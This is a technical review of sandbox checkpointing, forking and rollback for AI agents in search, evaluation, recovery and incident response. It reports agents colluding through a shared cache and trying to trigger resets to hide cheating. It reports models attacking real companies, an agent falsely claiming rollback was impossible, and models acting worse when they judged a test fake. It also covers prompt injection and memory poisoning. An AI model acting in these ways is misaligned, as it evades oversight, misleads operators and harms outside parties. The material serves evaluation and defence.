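Tree search needs a reliable way to score unfinished work. This is hard in coding because a half-finished repair and a hopeless one can fail the same tests. If the scores have little to do with the final result, the search picks branches almost at random and still spends compute on all the ones it discards.

A strong agent may also search well enough on its own. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave an agent running on the GLM 5.2 model 24 hours for each of 29 machine-learning tasks. They compared four ways of choosing what to work on next: continuing from the latest solution, continuing from the best one, using a formula similar to UCT, and starting afresh every time. None was significantly better than another. The largest gap, 2.7 percentile points on a ranking against human competitors, could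 easily have been due to chance. A single 24-hour session won medals more often than any of the four.

Best-of-N was also the worst at selecting its best solution. The solution that scored best on the agent's own validation data ranked 6.8 points below the best one the agent had produced, compared with 1.9 points for the single long session.

These results seem to conflict with those for fork-and-flush, but differences between the experiments could explain why. Cai and colleagues' agents received scores from the real grader, while Brilliantov and colleagues' agents relied on their own noisy estimates. Some of the fork-and-flush runs also lasted several days, giving agents more time to get stuck. In the machine-learning tests, one round of work could take up to six hours, so a search might have had only four rounds to use its selection rule.

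Branching saves little when the shared part of the task is short or easy to repeat. Evidence on how long sandboxes take to start is mixed. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that setup takes little time on average, although a few sandboxes take much longer. *NitroBox*, which presents a faster sandbox for training, describes creating and resetting containers as an important part of the time an attempt takes. Even where setup is slow, a snapshot of the prepared starting state removes most of the delay, and the further gain from branching later depends on how much work the agent has done since that snapshot.

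Forks are least useful when they all inherit the same wrong idea. If the debugging agent has blamed the backend for a frontend fault, eight forks made after that diagnosis may produce eight backend fixes. An agent that is unsure of the cause should fork before settling on a diagnosis. In the 40-step example, forking at step 10 would take 250 steps instead of 110, but each branch could diagnose the fault independently.

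## What do saved states add to the evaluation of agents?

An evaluator wants to measure what an agent does, whereas search and training use forks to get a better result from it. Every evaluation run should therefore start from a known state, and the measurement shouldn't change that state.

### A clean start for every run

OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs, resets a virtual machine to a saved image before each task. It then sets up the task, for example by opening a spreadsheet, and a script checks the result at the end. Without the reset, a file that one agent moved could make the next task easier or harder.

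*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same code one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code was reset to a correct state each time, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

Resetting the sandbox doesn't make runs independent if they share something outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents all installed software from the same package server, and about 1,200 of them used its cache as a message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator. Ten hours after one agent had set up the main board, a new agent with the same task,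 in a new sandbox, asked for the first agent's notes and received them. To keep runs independent, an evaluator has to reset such services too, or give each run its own.

### Continuing a long evaluation after a crash

Some evaluations run for days, so a crash near the end wastes a lot of work. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can save checkpoints of a run at intervals and resume from the latest one. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, each checkpoint contains the agent's state (such as its messages), chosen folders from the sandbox, and the run's event history and stored data. Inspect saves only between turns, so a ten-minute command can delay a checkpoint by that long.

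To resume a run, Inspect starts a fresh sandbox, runs the task's setup script and copies the saved folders back. It doesn't save process memory, so running programs and open sockets (the endpoints of network connections) are lost. The debugging agent would get back the code edits in its home folder, but not the packages it had installed elsewhere, and it would have to restart its servers. Inspect also leaves out every folder named `.cache`. It restores an agent's own variables only if the agent's developer has registered them with Inspect.

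METR runs Inspect evaluations on a platform called Hawk, which uses the same mechanism with different defaults. Checkpointing is off by default in both. The table compares the defaults that apply once it is enabled, based on UK AISI's guide and METR's *Checkpointing & resume*.

| | Inspect | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| When it saves | Every 500,000 tokens | Every 10 minutes |
| Sandbox files it saves | The home folder | None, unless someone names the folders |
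| Checkpoints after a successful run | Deleted | Kept |

Hawk's default for files is risky for coding tasks. Unless someone names folders to save, a resumed agent has its whole conversation but not the work it did in the sandbox. Wu and colleagues' recovery tests suggest that such an agent would often fail.

An evaluator may also discover too late that there are no checkpoints. The agent's own code has to support checkpointing, and if it doesn't, Hawk saves nothing and reports no error. Both systems let a run continue after any number of failed saves unless the evaluator sets a maximum. METR therefore recommends a short trial before an evaluation that will take days.

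### How limits carry over

Each checkpoint records the tokens, turns, time and money a run has used so far. After a crash, Inspect continues counting from these totals, so restarting doesn't reset the agent's limits. Inspect doesn't count the time between the crash and the restart.

Work done between the last checkpoint and a crash doesn't count toward the token limit either. If a run with a limit of 10 million tokens saves a checkpoint at 6 million and crashes at 6.3 million, it resumes with 4 million left, so the agent can use 10.3 million in total. The difference is small if checkpoints are frequent.

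Inspect doesn't carry over limits that apply only to part of a run, such as a token limit for one subtask. It also stops enforcing time limits when the agent has finished and only scoring has to run again, because otherwise a run that had used all its time could never be scored.

On Hawk, an operator can resume a run with changed settings. This is useful when the scoring program crashes after the agent has finished, because the operator can repair the program and keep the agent's work. METR also lists token and time limits as safe to change, but "safe" here means only that the checkpoint will still load. If an operator raises the limits for some runs halfway through, their results are no longer comparable with those of the other runs.

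### Why Inspect refuses some files

Inspect writes the saved files into the new sandbox as root, the account with full rights. The agent may have created those files, so restoring them without checks could give the agent access it didn't have before. For example, the new sandbox might contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. If the link pointed outside the saved folders, Inspect could follow it and overwrite a system file. To prevent this, Inspect removes any existing symbolic links from those folders in the new sandbox before it writes anything.

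Inspect refuses a checkpoint if it contains any of the following:

- a file outside the folders that the evaluator chose to save
- a hard link (a second name for the same file) to something outside those folders
- a device file, named pipe or socket, which connects to hardware or a running program instead of holding data
- an ordinary file with a setuid or setgid mark, which makes a program run with the rights of its owner or group, or with a sticky bit

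If a setuid program were restored with root as its owner, anyone who ran it could act as root. But a single setuid file makes the whole run impossible to resume. A capable agent might well build one in a hacking evaluation, so the runs that can't resume may differ from the rest. UK AISI advises keeping such files outside the saved folders.

### Testing without changing what is tested

An evaluator can test an agent's work before the agent has finished by forking the sandbox, running the tests in the copy and then discarding the copy. This keeps the tests' leftover files away from the agent. The evaluator can also put hidden tests in the copy, so the agent never has access to them.

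DeltaBox restores a checkpoint after the tests, which Dong and colleagues say is practical only because saving and restoring take milliseconds. The restore covers the agent's process and the task's code repository, but not files elsewhere in the virtual machine, so a test that writes to a database outside the repository could still affect the agent's later work. Discarding a fork of the whole machine would remove those changes too, but not a record the test had created on an outside server.

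### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Rerunning an agent many times from the same point shows whether its behaviour there was typical. Anthropic did this in September 2026 when it investigated incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions per run, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the runs, so the original decision to stop may have been lucky.

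Anthropic reran the model from the transcript rather than from a restored sandbox, and used another Claude model to simulate the results of its commands. This kept the reruns away from the real companies, but Anthropic acknowledges that simulated results can't reproduce the original environment perfectly. METR couldn't rerun about 95% of the ExploitGym agents it investigated because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind them.

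A small number of runs can easily miss a rare behaviour. If the true rate is 5.5%, ten independent runs from the same point have a 43% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, and fifty have a 94% chance. *RESCUE* (2026), which studies alarms for robots, limits the number of runs by starting with four branches from each checkpoint and increasing this to 16 only where the result is close to the relevant threshold. It also uses a cautious estimate of the success rate, the 25th percentile of a Bayesian range, so four successes out of four count as about 86%.

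All these runs measure the rate from one particular moment. To estimate the rate for a whole class of situations, an evaluator needs several starting points. Forks from the same point tend to behave alike, which makes the estimate less precise than the number of runs suggests:

variance of the estimated rate = [*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* × *m*)] × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Here *p* is the overall rate, *n* the number of starting points, *m* the number of forks from each, and *r* the correlation between two forks from the same point. If *r* is 0, the forks are independent and the second factor is 1. If *r* is 1, all the forks from a point give the same result, so one fork per point would have been enough.

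With ten forks from each of ten points and an *r* of 0.5, the second factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 100 runs then carry as much information as 100 / 5.5, or about 18, independent runs. Adding more forks helps very little, because even an unlimited number from ten points can't carry more information than *n* / *r* = 20 independent runs. Anthropic similarly notes that when it asked models follow-up questions, more samples from the same actions would have added little precision because the samples were highly correlated.

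The best split between starting points and forks depends on how many steps each takes. The table assumes that reaching a starting point takes 30 steps and each fork takes 10 more, as in the earlier 40-step example.

| Starting points | Forks from each | Total steps | Worth in independent runs, *r* = 0.5 | Worth in independent runs, *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,300 | 18 | 69 |
| 26 | 2 | 1,300 | 35 | 50 |
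| 32 | 1 | 1,280 | 32 | 32 |

In general, the most efficient number of forks from each point is about

√[(cost of reaching a point / cost of a fork) × (1 − *r*) / *r*]

which gives 1.7 forks when *r* is 0.5 and 7.5 when it is 0.05. The evaluator has to estimate *r* from a small trial first.

A result from training also suggests that extra forks from the same point bring limited gains. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses forks to train software engineering agents, reports that using two forks at each decision point instead of one improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 21%. The improvement would have been 41% if randomness in the forks had been the only source of noise.

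### Testing a cause by changing one thing

Comparing runs with and without a suspected cause can also help to decide between two explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic compared runs from edited transcripts to test whether the model continued because it didn't take the company seriously as a real business or because it thought it had permission.

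| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that access was forbidden made a large difference. This supports the second explanation.

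Inserting any text can change a model's behavior, so an edit needs a control. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the situation was real into the research model's reasoning, the model stopped its attack in every run. It stopped in 14% of runs with a neutral statement and 5.5% with no insertion, so 14% is the fairer baseline for judging the effect of the first statement.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a control a placebo. They also describe three changes that can test an explanation: repairing an error in the agent's history, inserting one, and attributing the same words to a different source. In one experiment they cite, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it as coming from elsewhere, such as a user or a tool. Models then explicitly corrected it more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

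Editing the conversation doesn't change the machine. If a misleading error message led the debugging agent to migrate half a database, removing the message would leave a half-migrated database that nothing in the conversation explains. The agent would be unlikely to meet that mismatch in a normal run. To measure the message's full effect, including the damage to the database, the evaluator has to fork the sandbox before the message appears.

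The correlation between forks is useful in these comparisons. Some starting points make a behaviour more likely than others, but this difference cancels out if each point supplies forks both with and without the change. If the change has the same effect at every point, then

variance of the difference ≈ 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) / (*n* × *m*)

where *m* is now the number of forks in each group from each point. With ten points, ten forks per group and an *r* of 0.5, the 100 forks in each group are as informative as 200 independent runs. The same design was worth only 18 independent runs for estimating an overall rate. An evaluator with few starting points can therefore learn more about causes than about rates.

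In a fully deterministic environment, one pair of branches can be enough to show a change's effect. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator that repeats a run bit for bit when given the same seed and actions, so any difference between two branches must come from the change. An agent's model usually adds randomness, so each group needs many runs. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that a fork doesn't prove a cause by itself, and that researchers must still state their controls, number of repeats and any other factors that could explain the result.

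### Checking the restored state against the original

All of this assumes that a restored agent starts in the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on a benchmark with simulated tool failures, using a fixed procedure in place of a language model. They saved 24 states, restored each five times and compared the continuations with the original run. The saved copies were identical, and the five restored runs always agreed with one another. But the restored runs differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and for 20 when it was 20%.

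The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator that decided when a tool would fail. The restored runs all began at the same wrong position, so comparing them with one another couldn't reveal the error. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, all 24 states matched the original. A whole-machine snapshot would include this position only if the program that draws the numbers runs inside the machine.

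Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing restored, unedited runs with a run that was never restored. *RESCUE* also requires a restored checkpoint to reproduce its original run. It isn't clear how much errors introduced by restoring matter in practice, because the final grade was the same in every run of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, and they didn't measure whether the errors would change the behaviour of a language-model agent.

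To check a restore, the evaluator should use random numbers that reproduce the original tool failures. But to estimate how often an agent succeeds when tools are unreliable, the evaluator should give each fork different random numbers, because otherwise the results will only show how the agent responds to one set of failures.

### Signs of a restore that an agent can notice

An agent may notice that its machine has changed. After Inspect resumes a run, for example, a server that was running earlier in the conversation may have stopped. The clock may have jumped by days since the last command, or a login may have expired.

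The ExploitGym agents noticed restores without help from the evaluator. Their containers sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, which also erased the agents' recent memory, but messages on the shared board survived. METR describes how the agents compared reports of these resets and how one built a program that posted to the board at regular intervals, so the others could tell when a reset had happened because the posts stopped. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to remove evidence of cheating from their transcripts, but METR found no sign that they succeeded in the period it examined. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because of resets. An evaluator should therefore keep the log somewhere that a restore can't change.

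A model may also treat an odd date or clock as evidence that it is in a test. Anthropic found this reasoning in incidents where the models were connected to the real internet. The research model raised the possibility that it was in a sealed copy of the internet set in the future. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, the model answered 5% and cited a "simulated clock" as one reason. A sandbox restored with the wrong time would give a model better grounds for concluding that it is in a test.

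If signs of a restore lead an agent to conclude that its situation is fake, the result of a safety evaluation could change. Anthropic built simulated hacking tasks and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every one of those runs, the model believed that the situation was fake in some way. Signs of a restore could therefore make an agent act more harmfully than it would in real use. They could also make it more careful if it suspects that someone is watching. Correcting the clock and restarting services before the agent continues would remove the most obvious signs. Comparing restored runs with uninterrupted ones would show whether the remaining signs affect the agent's behavior.

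### Choosing the starting points and counting the runs

Investigators often choose a starting point because they know what happened next. Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from the moment it committed to uploading a malicious package to a public software library, and the model went ahead about 77% of the time. That doesn't mean it would do so in 77% of all hacking tests. The overall rate also depends on how many runs reach such a moment:

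overall rate by this route = share of runs that reach the moment × share of forks that then show the behaviour

If one run in 200 reached it, the rate by this route would be about 0.4%. An evaluator who wants a general rate should set a rule for choosing starting points before looking at the outcomes, such as starting from the first time each agent is refused access to something.

The earlier part of the transcript also influences the forks. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Claude Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the conversation, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. A model forked from a late point therefore tends to continue what it was already doing. When Anthropic ran newer models from the same transcripts, they started with another model's actions, which they might never have taken themselves, so Anthropic also tested them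 from the beginning in simulated environments.

Crashes can also distort a result. If 100 runs start, 80 finish and 40 of those succeed, the success rate is 50% among finished runs but 40% among all runs. Leaving out the 20 crashed runs would be reasonable if a power failure had stopped them at random, but misleading if the agents had crashed their own sandboxes by using up the memory or had created files that Inspect will not restore.

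Resuming those runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because each agent gets another chance from its last checkpoint and may avoid the mistake. If the evaluator reports only the successful retry, the results hide the original failure, just as they would if someone reran an agent until it passed. The evaluator should decide in advance which crashes allow a resume, and report separately how many runs started, crashed, resumed and never finished.

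## Can a restore undo an agent's mistakes or an intrusion?

A restore is most reliable after a crash, because the operator knows when the crash happened and nothing on the machine is hostile. A mistake is harder to undo, because someone has to notice it first. An intrusion is even harder to undo, because the attacker's changes may already be in the snapshot.

### Recovering from a crash

In the 50-task crash test, a live model failed most of the tasks when the agent got back its conversation and files but not its running processes. Suppose the debugging agent's sandbox crashes after the agent has started its two servers. The restored conversation shows that both servers started, but neither is running now. When the next request to the backend fails, the agent has good reason to suspect the fix it has just written, and it may start changing correct code.

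Wu and colleagues then tested their own system, Crab, on 100 tasks for each of three agents. They replayed recorded model responses and crashed each sandbox once at a random point. The table gives the share of tasks that still succeeded.

| Agent and tasks | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 13% | 28% | 100% |
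| iFlow, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent, software bugs (SWE-bench) | 9% | 100% | 100% |

Saving files alone was enough for the software-bug tasks because the grader checks only the final code change and the tasks rarely need a program to keep running. An operator whose agents only edit code may therefore not need to save processes.

### How Crab decides what to save

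Crab runs on the host and saves ordinary containers. It tries to save only when a turn has changed something, but the command alone often doesn't show whether anything changed. In the command-line tests, 60% of the agent's tool calls were shell commands, and a command such as `python script.py` might print a number or start a server. Crab therefore checks what has happened to the machine, whereas DeltaBox uses rules to recognise harmless commands.

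Its inspector records file changes using eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. It also checks which processes have started or ended, and whether the remaining ones have written to their memory. It is supposed to count only changes that last until the end of the turn, so a shell process that has exited by then makes no difference.

The coordinator is a proxy between the agent and the model. The agent sends a request to the model only after it has finished its commands for that turn. The coordinator forwards the request, queries the inspector and orders a checkpoint if one is necessary. If the model responds before the checkpoint is complete, the coordinator holds the response until it is, so the agent can't start its next turn before its current state is saved.

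The checkpoint engine handles checkpoints for all sandboxes on the host, using CRIU to save processes and ZFS to save files. It gives priority to agents whose model response has already arrived, because they are waiting for the checkpoint to finish.

A recovery point in Crab can combine processes saved at one turn with files saved at a later one. This is safe only if the processes haven't changed in between, so Crab relies on its inspector to detect changes. Wu and colleagues checked the inspector by hand on 2,063 turns of one agent. It found all 99 turns that changed processes and all 575 that changed files. It also reported file changes in 34 turns that had none, but such an error only causes an unnecessary save.

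An agent that runs inside the container changes its own memory at every turn, so Crab ignores the agent's process when it decides whether to save. After a restore, the agent can be a few turns behind the files. If it continued from there, it might add the same line to a file twice. To prevent this, the coordinator uses a log to answer the agent's repeated requests, without rerunning the commands, until the agent has caught up.

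If the agent runs outside the container, the coordinator reruns any command that the crash interrupted. Rerunning works for a file edit, but it could repeat an effect outside the sandbox.

### The cost of saving less and saving more

Across the three sets of tasks, 82% of 21,232 turns changed no state needed for recovery. The share was 87% for Claude Code, 75% for SWE-agent and 70% for iFlow. With one crash per task, Crab took at most 1.9% longer than runs without crashes or checkpoints.

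Saving everything at every turn was just as fast with 16 sandboxes on a host, but not with 96. With 96, it was slower than saving nothing and starting over after a crash. A Claude Code task took 476 seconds with full checkpoints, 201 seconds when the agent started over, and 126 seconds without crashes or checkpoints. The sandboxes were competing for the same storage. When 64 of them each saved 1 GB of process memory at once, the saves took 47 seconds.

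To avoid delaying tasks, Crab still has to do its work while the model is responding. With 96 sandboxes and no crashes, the worst-affected 5% of tasks spent at least 3.65% of their time waiting for checkpoints. Daytona is adapting the method in its research projects, but notes that the published results don't describe its own service.

Crab's checkpoints can also be used to move sandboxes off discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice. Saving a sandbox and restoring it on another machine typically took 0.71 seconds, so the move added little time as long as a replacement was ready in time. In a simulation of branched training attempts, reusing checkpoints reduced the number of tokens by 40 to 64%. Running predicted actions early in a fork shortened the median software task by 8%, with a simulated predictor that was right about half the time.

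### Giving the agent a rollback command

An agent that deletes a file or breaks an installation usually tries to repair the damage with more commands. Wu and colleagues examined two successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 in which such repairs made up much of the work. In one, the agent had to start a small Linux system in an emulator. It cleaned up after failed attempts six times, which took 17 of its 52 steps. It was stuck for about three minutes because it couldn't kill a process that was occupying a network port. In the other run, it sorted 17 documents with four scripts, the first three of which put files in the wrong folders.

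Wu and colleagues estimated the benefit of a rollback command by replacing each repair in the recordings with a one-second restore. The first run became 29% shorter. The second became only 3% shorter, but the repairs had used 36% of its tokens. No agent used the command in this test. The estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that the agent would have noticed each mistake at the same moment, chosen the right checkpoint and otherwise acted as before.

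*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with live agents. The system shows the agent a list of earlier points, and the agent picks one and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the workspace files and the conversation from that point and adds the note.

In one task, an agent had to repair an astronomy library and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. A wrong setting made its catalogue program overwrite them. An agent without rollback tried to recreate the files but couldn't reproduce their contents. Another agent restarted from the beginning 26 times, which restored the files but discarded its repairs, and never finished. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the program ran, kept its repairs and completed the task.

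The table compares three ways to proceed after a failed check, using GPT-5.4. MettleBench is Zhuang and colleagues' own set of 82 engineering tasks.

| After a failed check, the agent | Solved on MettleBench | Solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from the current state | 62.2% | 78.7% |
| Starts again with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| Can roll back with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 83.1% |

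MettleBench contains many steps that ordinary commands can't reverse, which favours rollback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain from rolling back instead of continuing was only four tasks out of 89. In these tests, an automatic checker also alerted the agent when its work was wrong. Without one, an agent would notice fewer of its mistakes.

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than not rolling back, with the agent solving 43.9% of MettleBench tasks instead of 62.2%. The full version restores both, but it covers only files in the workspace folder, so it can't repair a broken package elsewhere on the machine.

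Preventing mistakes is an alternative to undoing them, but it can also keep the agent from finishing its task. Zhuang and colleagues also tried a small guard model that blocked any action it classified as unsafe, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 34.1%. A better guard might interfere less. Still, if a step is easy to undo, letting the agent try it may be better than blocking it on suspicion.

### Who should decide on a rollback

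*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can request a rollback but not carry it out. A reviewer, which is another call to the same model, approves or rejects the request. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress at intervals, in case the agent has missed a problem. If the reviewer approves a rollback, a third call chooses the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. The system rejects requests that can't help, for example when the agent has changed nothing since the last rollback.

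On simulated science experiments, this method solved 76.8% of the tasks. It solved 73.4% when only the agent's requests could start a review. The agent probably missed some failures, but the gap is small. The timing of the reviews mattered more, since combining the agent's requests with reviews at fixed intervals solved only 69.0%. The reviewer had the final decision in every version, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that could restore directly would do worse.

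The main argument for giving agents this control is speed, because an operator with hundreds of sandboxes can't watch them all and a mistake is easiest to undo in the first few minutes. But an agent may misjudge the cause and discard work that the user wanted. It may also use a restore to hide what it did, as when some of the ExploitGym agents tried to trigger resets to erase evidence of cheating. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists the same technique among human intruders, who restore a cloud machine to an earlier snapshot to remove traces of their activity.

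Operators also need their own access to the snapshots, because an agent can misreport whether a rollback is possible. A draft playbook from AI Investigations cites a 2025 case in which an agent falsely said that it was impossible.

A sensible division of permissions is to let the agent return to checkpoints from its current task, while the harness performs and records each restore. Only the operator should be able to delete snapshots, restore to a point before the task began, or restore anything after a security alarm.

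### Records that a rollback must not change

As in an evaluation, the log should be kept where a rollback can't change it. AgentRewind starts a new log file at each rollback and records which run it came from and at which step, so an investigator can still read the log of the abandoned attempt.

Budgets need the same protection. Inspect stores the number of tokens used so far in each checkpoint, which works well after a crash but would fail if the agent could choose which checkpoint to restore. An agent with a limit of 10 million tokens could use 9 million, return to a checkpoint made at 2 million and have 8 million left again, and it could do this repeatedly. Yu and colleagues therefore don't reset the usage counters during a rollback, and they limit the number of rollbacks separately.

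| Record | What happens if a rollback resets it |
|---|---|
| Log of actions and rollbacks | Nobody can reconstruct the abandoned attempt |
| Tokens, time and money used | The agent gets its budget back |
| Number of rollbacks to each checkpoint | The agent can return to the same dead end indefinitely |
| Notes on failed attempts | The agent is likely to repeat its mistakes |
| List of effects outside the sandbox | The agent may repeat a payment or a message |

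Without the notes, AgentRewind solved 51.2% of the tasks instead of 87.8%. But the notes have to remain true after the restore. "The server started after the port was changed" is still useful then, while "the server is running" may no longer be true. Yu and colleagues also require each note to name the conditions under which something failed. They forbid general verdicts such as "this tool does not work", because the agent would then avoid the tool even where it would succeed.

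It is less clear how much of the old conversation to keep. In Planarian, Jinnan Guo and colleagues keep the whole conversation so that they don't interfere with how the harness manages it. In AgentRewind's tests, leaving the abandoned part in place reduced the success rate from 87.8% to 65.9%, even though the agent also had its notes. This suggests a short note is better than the full history, although the two systems present the restored state differently.

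Notes that survive a rollback can carry an attacker's instructions into the restored state if the agent was following those instructions when it wrote the notes.

### When a restore removes an intrusion

Attackers can take over an agent through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output and the model follows them. Suppose the debugging agent reads such an instruction in a forum post at 10:10. At 10:12, it saves the instruction as a user preference in its long-term memory, a database on another server that it consults in later tasks. At 14:00, it follows the instruction and installs a malicious package, which sets off an alarm.

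Restoring a snapshot from 13:00 removes the package, but the agent may install it again because the instruction is still in its memory and perhaps in its conversation. A snapshot from 10:00 predates everything the attacker did to the machine, but the forum post is still online, and an agent working on the same bug may well find it again. The operator therefore has to block the post or take away the permission the attacker used. If the attacker came in through a software flaw, the operator has to repair it after the restore, because the older snapshot contains the flaw too. The operator also has to replace any keys the attacker may have copied.

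The time of an alarm doesn't show when the intrusion began. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack in which a stored instruction stays inactive until a later request contains a trigger. So the operator should search the log for the first appearance of the attacker's text and restore the last snapshot taken before that point. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) recommends going back through the agent's steps and inspecting what the agent actually wrote, because resetting the message history doesn't undo those changes.

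A clean snapshot may no longer exist by the time anyone notices an intrusion. Modal's memory snapshots expire after seven days, so if an intrusion went unnoticed for eight days, only compromised snapshots would remain.

### Poisoned instructions that survive

How much of the attack a full restore removes depends on where the instructions are.

| Where the instructions are | Does restoring an older full snapshot remove them? |
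|---|---|
| Files and processes in the sandbox | Yes |
| Conversation, with the harness inside the sandbox | Yes, unless the harness stores it elsewhere |
| Conversation, with the harness outside | Only if someone also restores the matching conversation |
| Long-term memory on another server | No |
| Notes kept through rollbacks | No |

Long-term memory is especially hard to clean. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, assumes that the attacker acts only once, by inserting text into something the agent reads. The agent's memory system then carries the text into later tasks.

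*From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can follow the instruction again after being told in the conversation to ignore it, because the poisoned entry is still in storage and a later task can retrieve it.

The operator could return the whole memory to an earlier version, but this would also delete anything useful the agent has learned since. Removing single entries is difficult because harmful entries are entangled with useful ones, as *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) points out. The paper proposes using weak or indirect cues to expose harmful entries, then suppressing those that turn out to be poisoned.

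*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent agent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. A practical precaution is to record the source and time of every memory entry, and which older entries it builds on. An operator could then delete everything that came from the forum post, including later summaries of it.

### Snapshots that already contain the intrusion

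*Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that a snapshot covering more of the machine isn't necessarily safer to restore. If the operator takes a full snapshot after an intruder installs a malicious package, every copy started from it contains the package, and so does every later snapshot of those copies. Cleaning the original machine doesn't clean the copies or the snapshots. The damage could be large in training, where a single job on DeepSeek's platform can request 32,000 sandboxes.

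To find all the affected copies, the operator needs a record of which snapshot each sandbox and each later snapshot came from. Planarian stores the parent of every saved state, which is enough to trace the descendants of a compromised one. The operator can then stop those sandboxes and block restores of those snapshots. Code that a compromised fork has passed to a clean sandbox needs a separate review, because snapshot records don't include that transfer.

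Restoring a full snapshot resumes any malicious process that was running when the snapshot was taken. A filesystem snapshot doesn't save running processes, but a malicious file in it can start the process again at the next boot.

If nobody can tell when the intrusion began, it is safer to build a new machine from trusted sources and copy over only reviewed code. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry coalition's guidance on AI systems in general, suggests that operators first switch to a safe snapshot to contain the damage, then rebuild from a trusted baseline and test the result before returning it to full use.

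### What to save before restoring

Stopping an agent can destroy the only record of why it acted, because its context and memory disappear with the process. AI Investigations describes this as a conflict between containing an incident and preserving the evidence. Pausing the virtual machine largely avoids the conflict, because a paused machine can't act but keeps its memory. If the harness runs outside the virtual machine, the operator must also stop it from sending commands, but only after saving any part of the conversation that exists only in the harness's memory.

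The operator should revoke the agent's keys at once, because an attacker who has copied them can use them from another computer. The next step is to save the machine's memory and disk from the same moment. This has to happen before any restore in place, which would overwrite the compromised state. A snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include evidence held elsewhere, so the operator should also save:

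- the exact prompts and responses, with the model's version
- a copy of the agent's long-term memory
- the harness's log of commands and their results
- the host's record of network traffic
- the list of snapshots and restores, with the account that requested each one

Akto, a company that sells security software for agents, warns that a log of prompts and responses alone doesn't show what the agent did. The agent's own explanation can't replace a record of those actions, because it can be convincing but false.

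The saved machine may contain passwords, and its malicious processes will continue running as soon as someone resumes it. Investigators should work on a copy without network access and leave the original unchanged.

The list of restores can also reveal an attempt to hide evidence. MITRE recommends looking for restores by new or rarely used accounts, restores from unusual locations, and snapshots restored immediately after they are taken. Such events are harder to spot when agents roll back several times an hour. If the harness uses its own account for routine rollbacks, a restore from any other account stands out.

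## What goes wrong when an agent is paused and resumed later?

A long pause can have much the same effect as returning a sandbox to an earlier state, because everything outside the sandbox keeps changing. Suppose the debugging agent has a fix ready at 17:00 on Friday and needs a person to approve it. If the operator pauses the sandbox then and resumes it at 9:00 on Monday, the machine is 64 hours behind the systems it works with.

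### Why operators pause agents

Agents often wait for people. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 178,799 sessions from one day of real use and found that many sat idle for minutes to hours between steps while their state stayed loaded. In controlled tests, a single session's sandbox used up to 28 GB of memory. Moving idle state out of memory reduced memory use by a factor of 4.6.

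Some pauses have nothing to do with the task. A cloud provider may take back a discounted machine at short notice, or a training job may lose its GPUs. E2B limits sandboxes on its Pro plan to 24 hours of continuous running, but a pause resets the timer, so a longer job needs at least one pause a day. An operator may also want to stop an agent and inspect what it has done.

The model's reply usually arrives before the whole machine could be saved. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) measured a median of 2.7 seconds per model reply on AWS's agent service, and E2B needs longer than that to save one gibibyte of memory.

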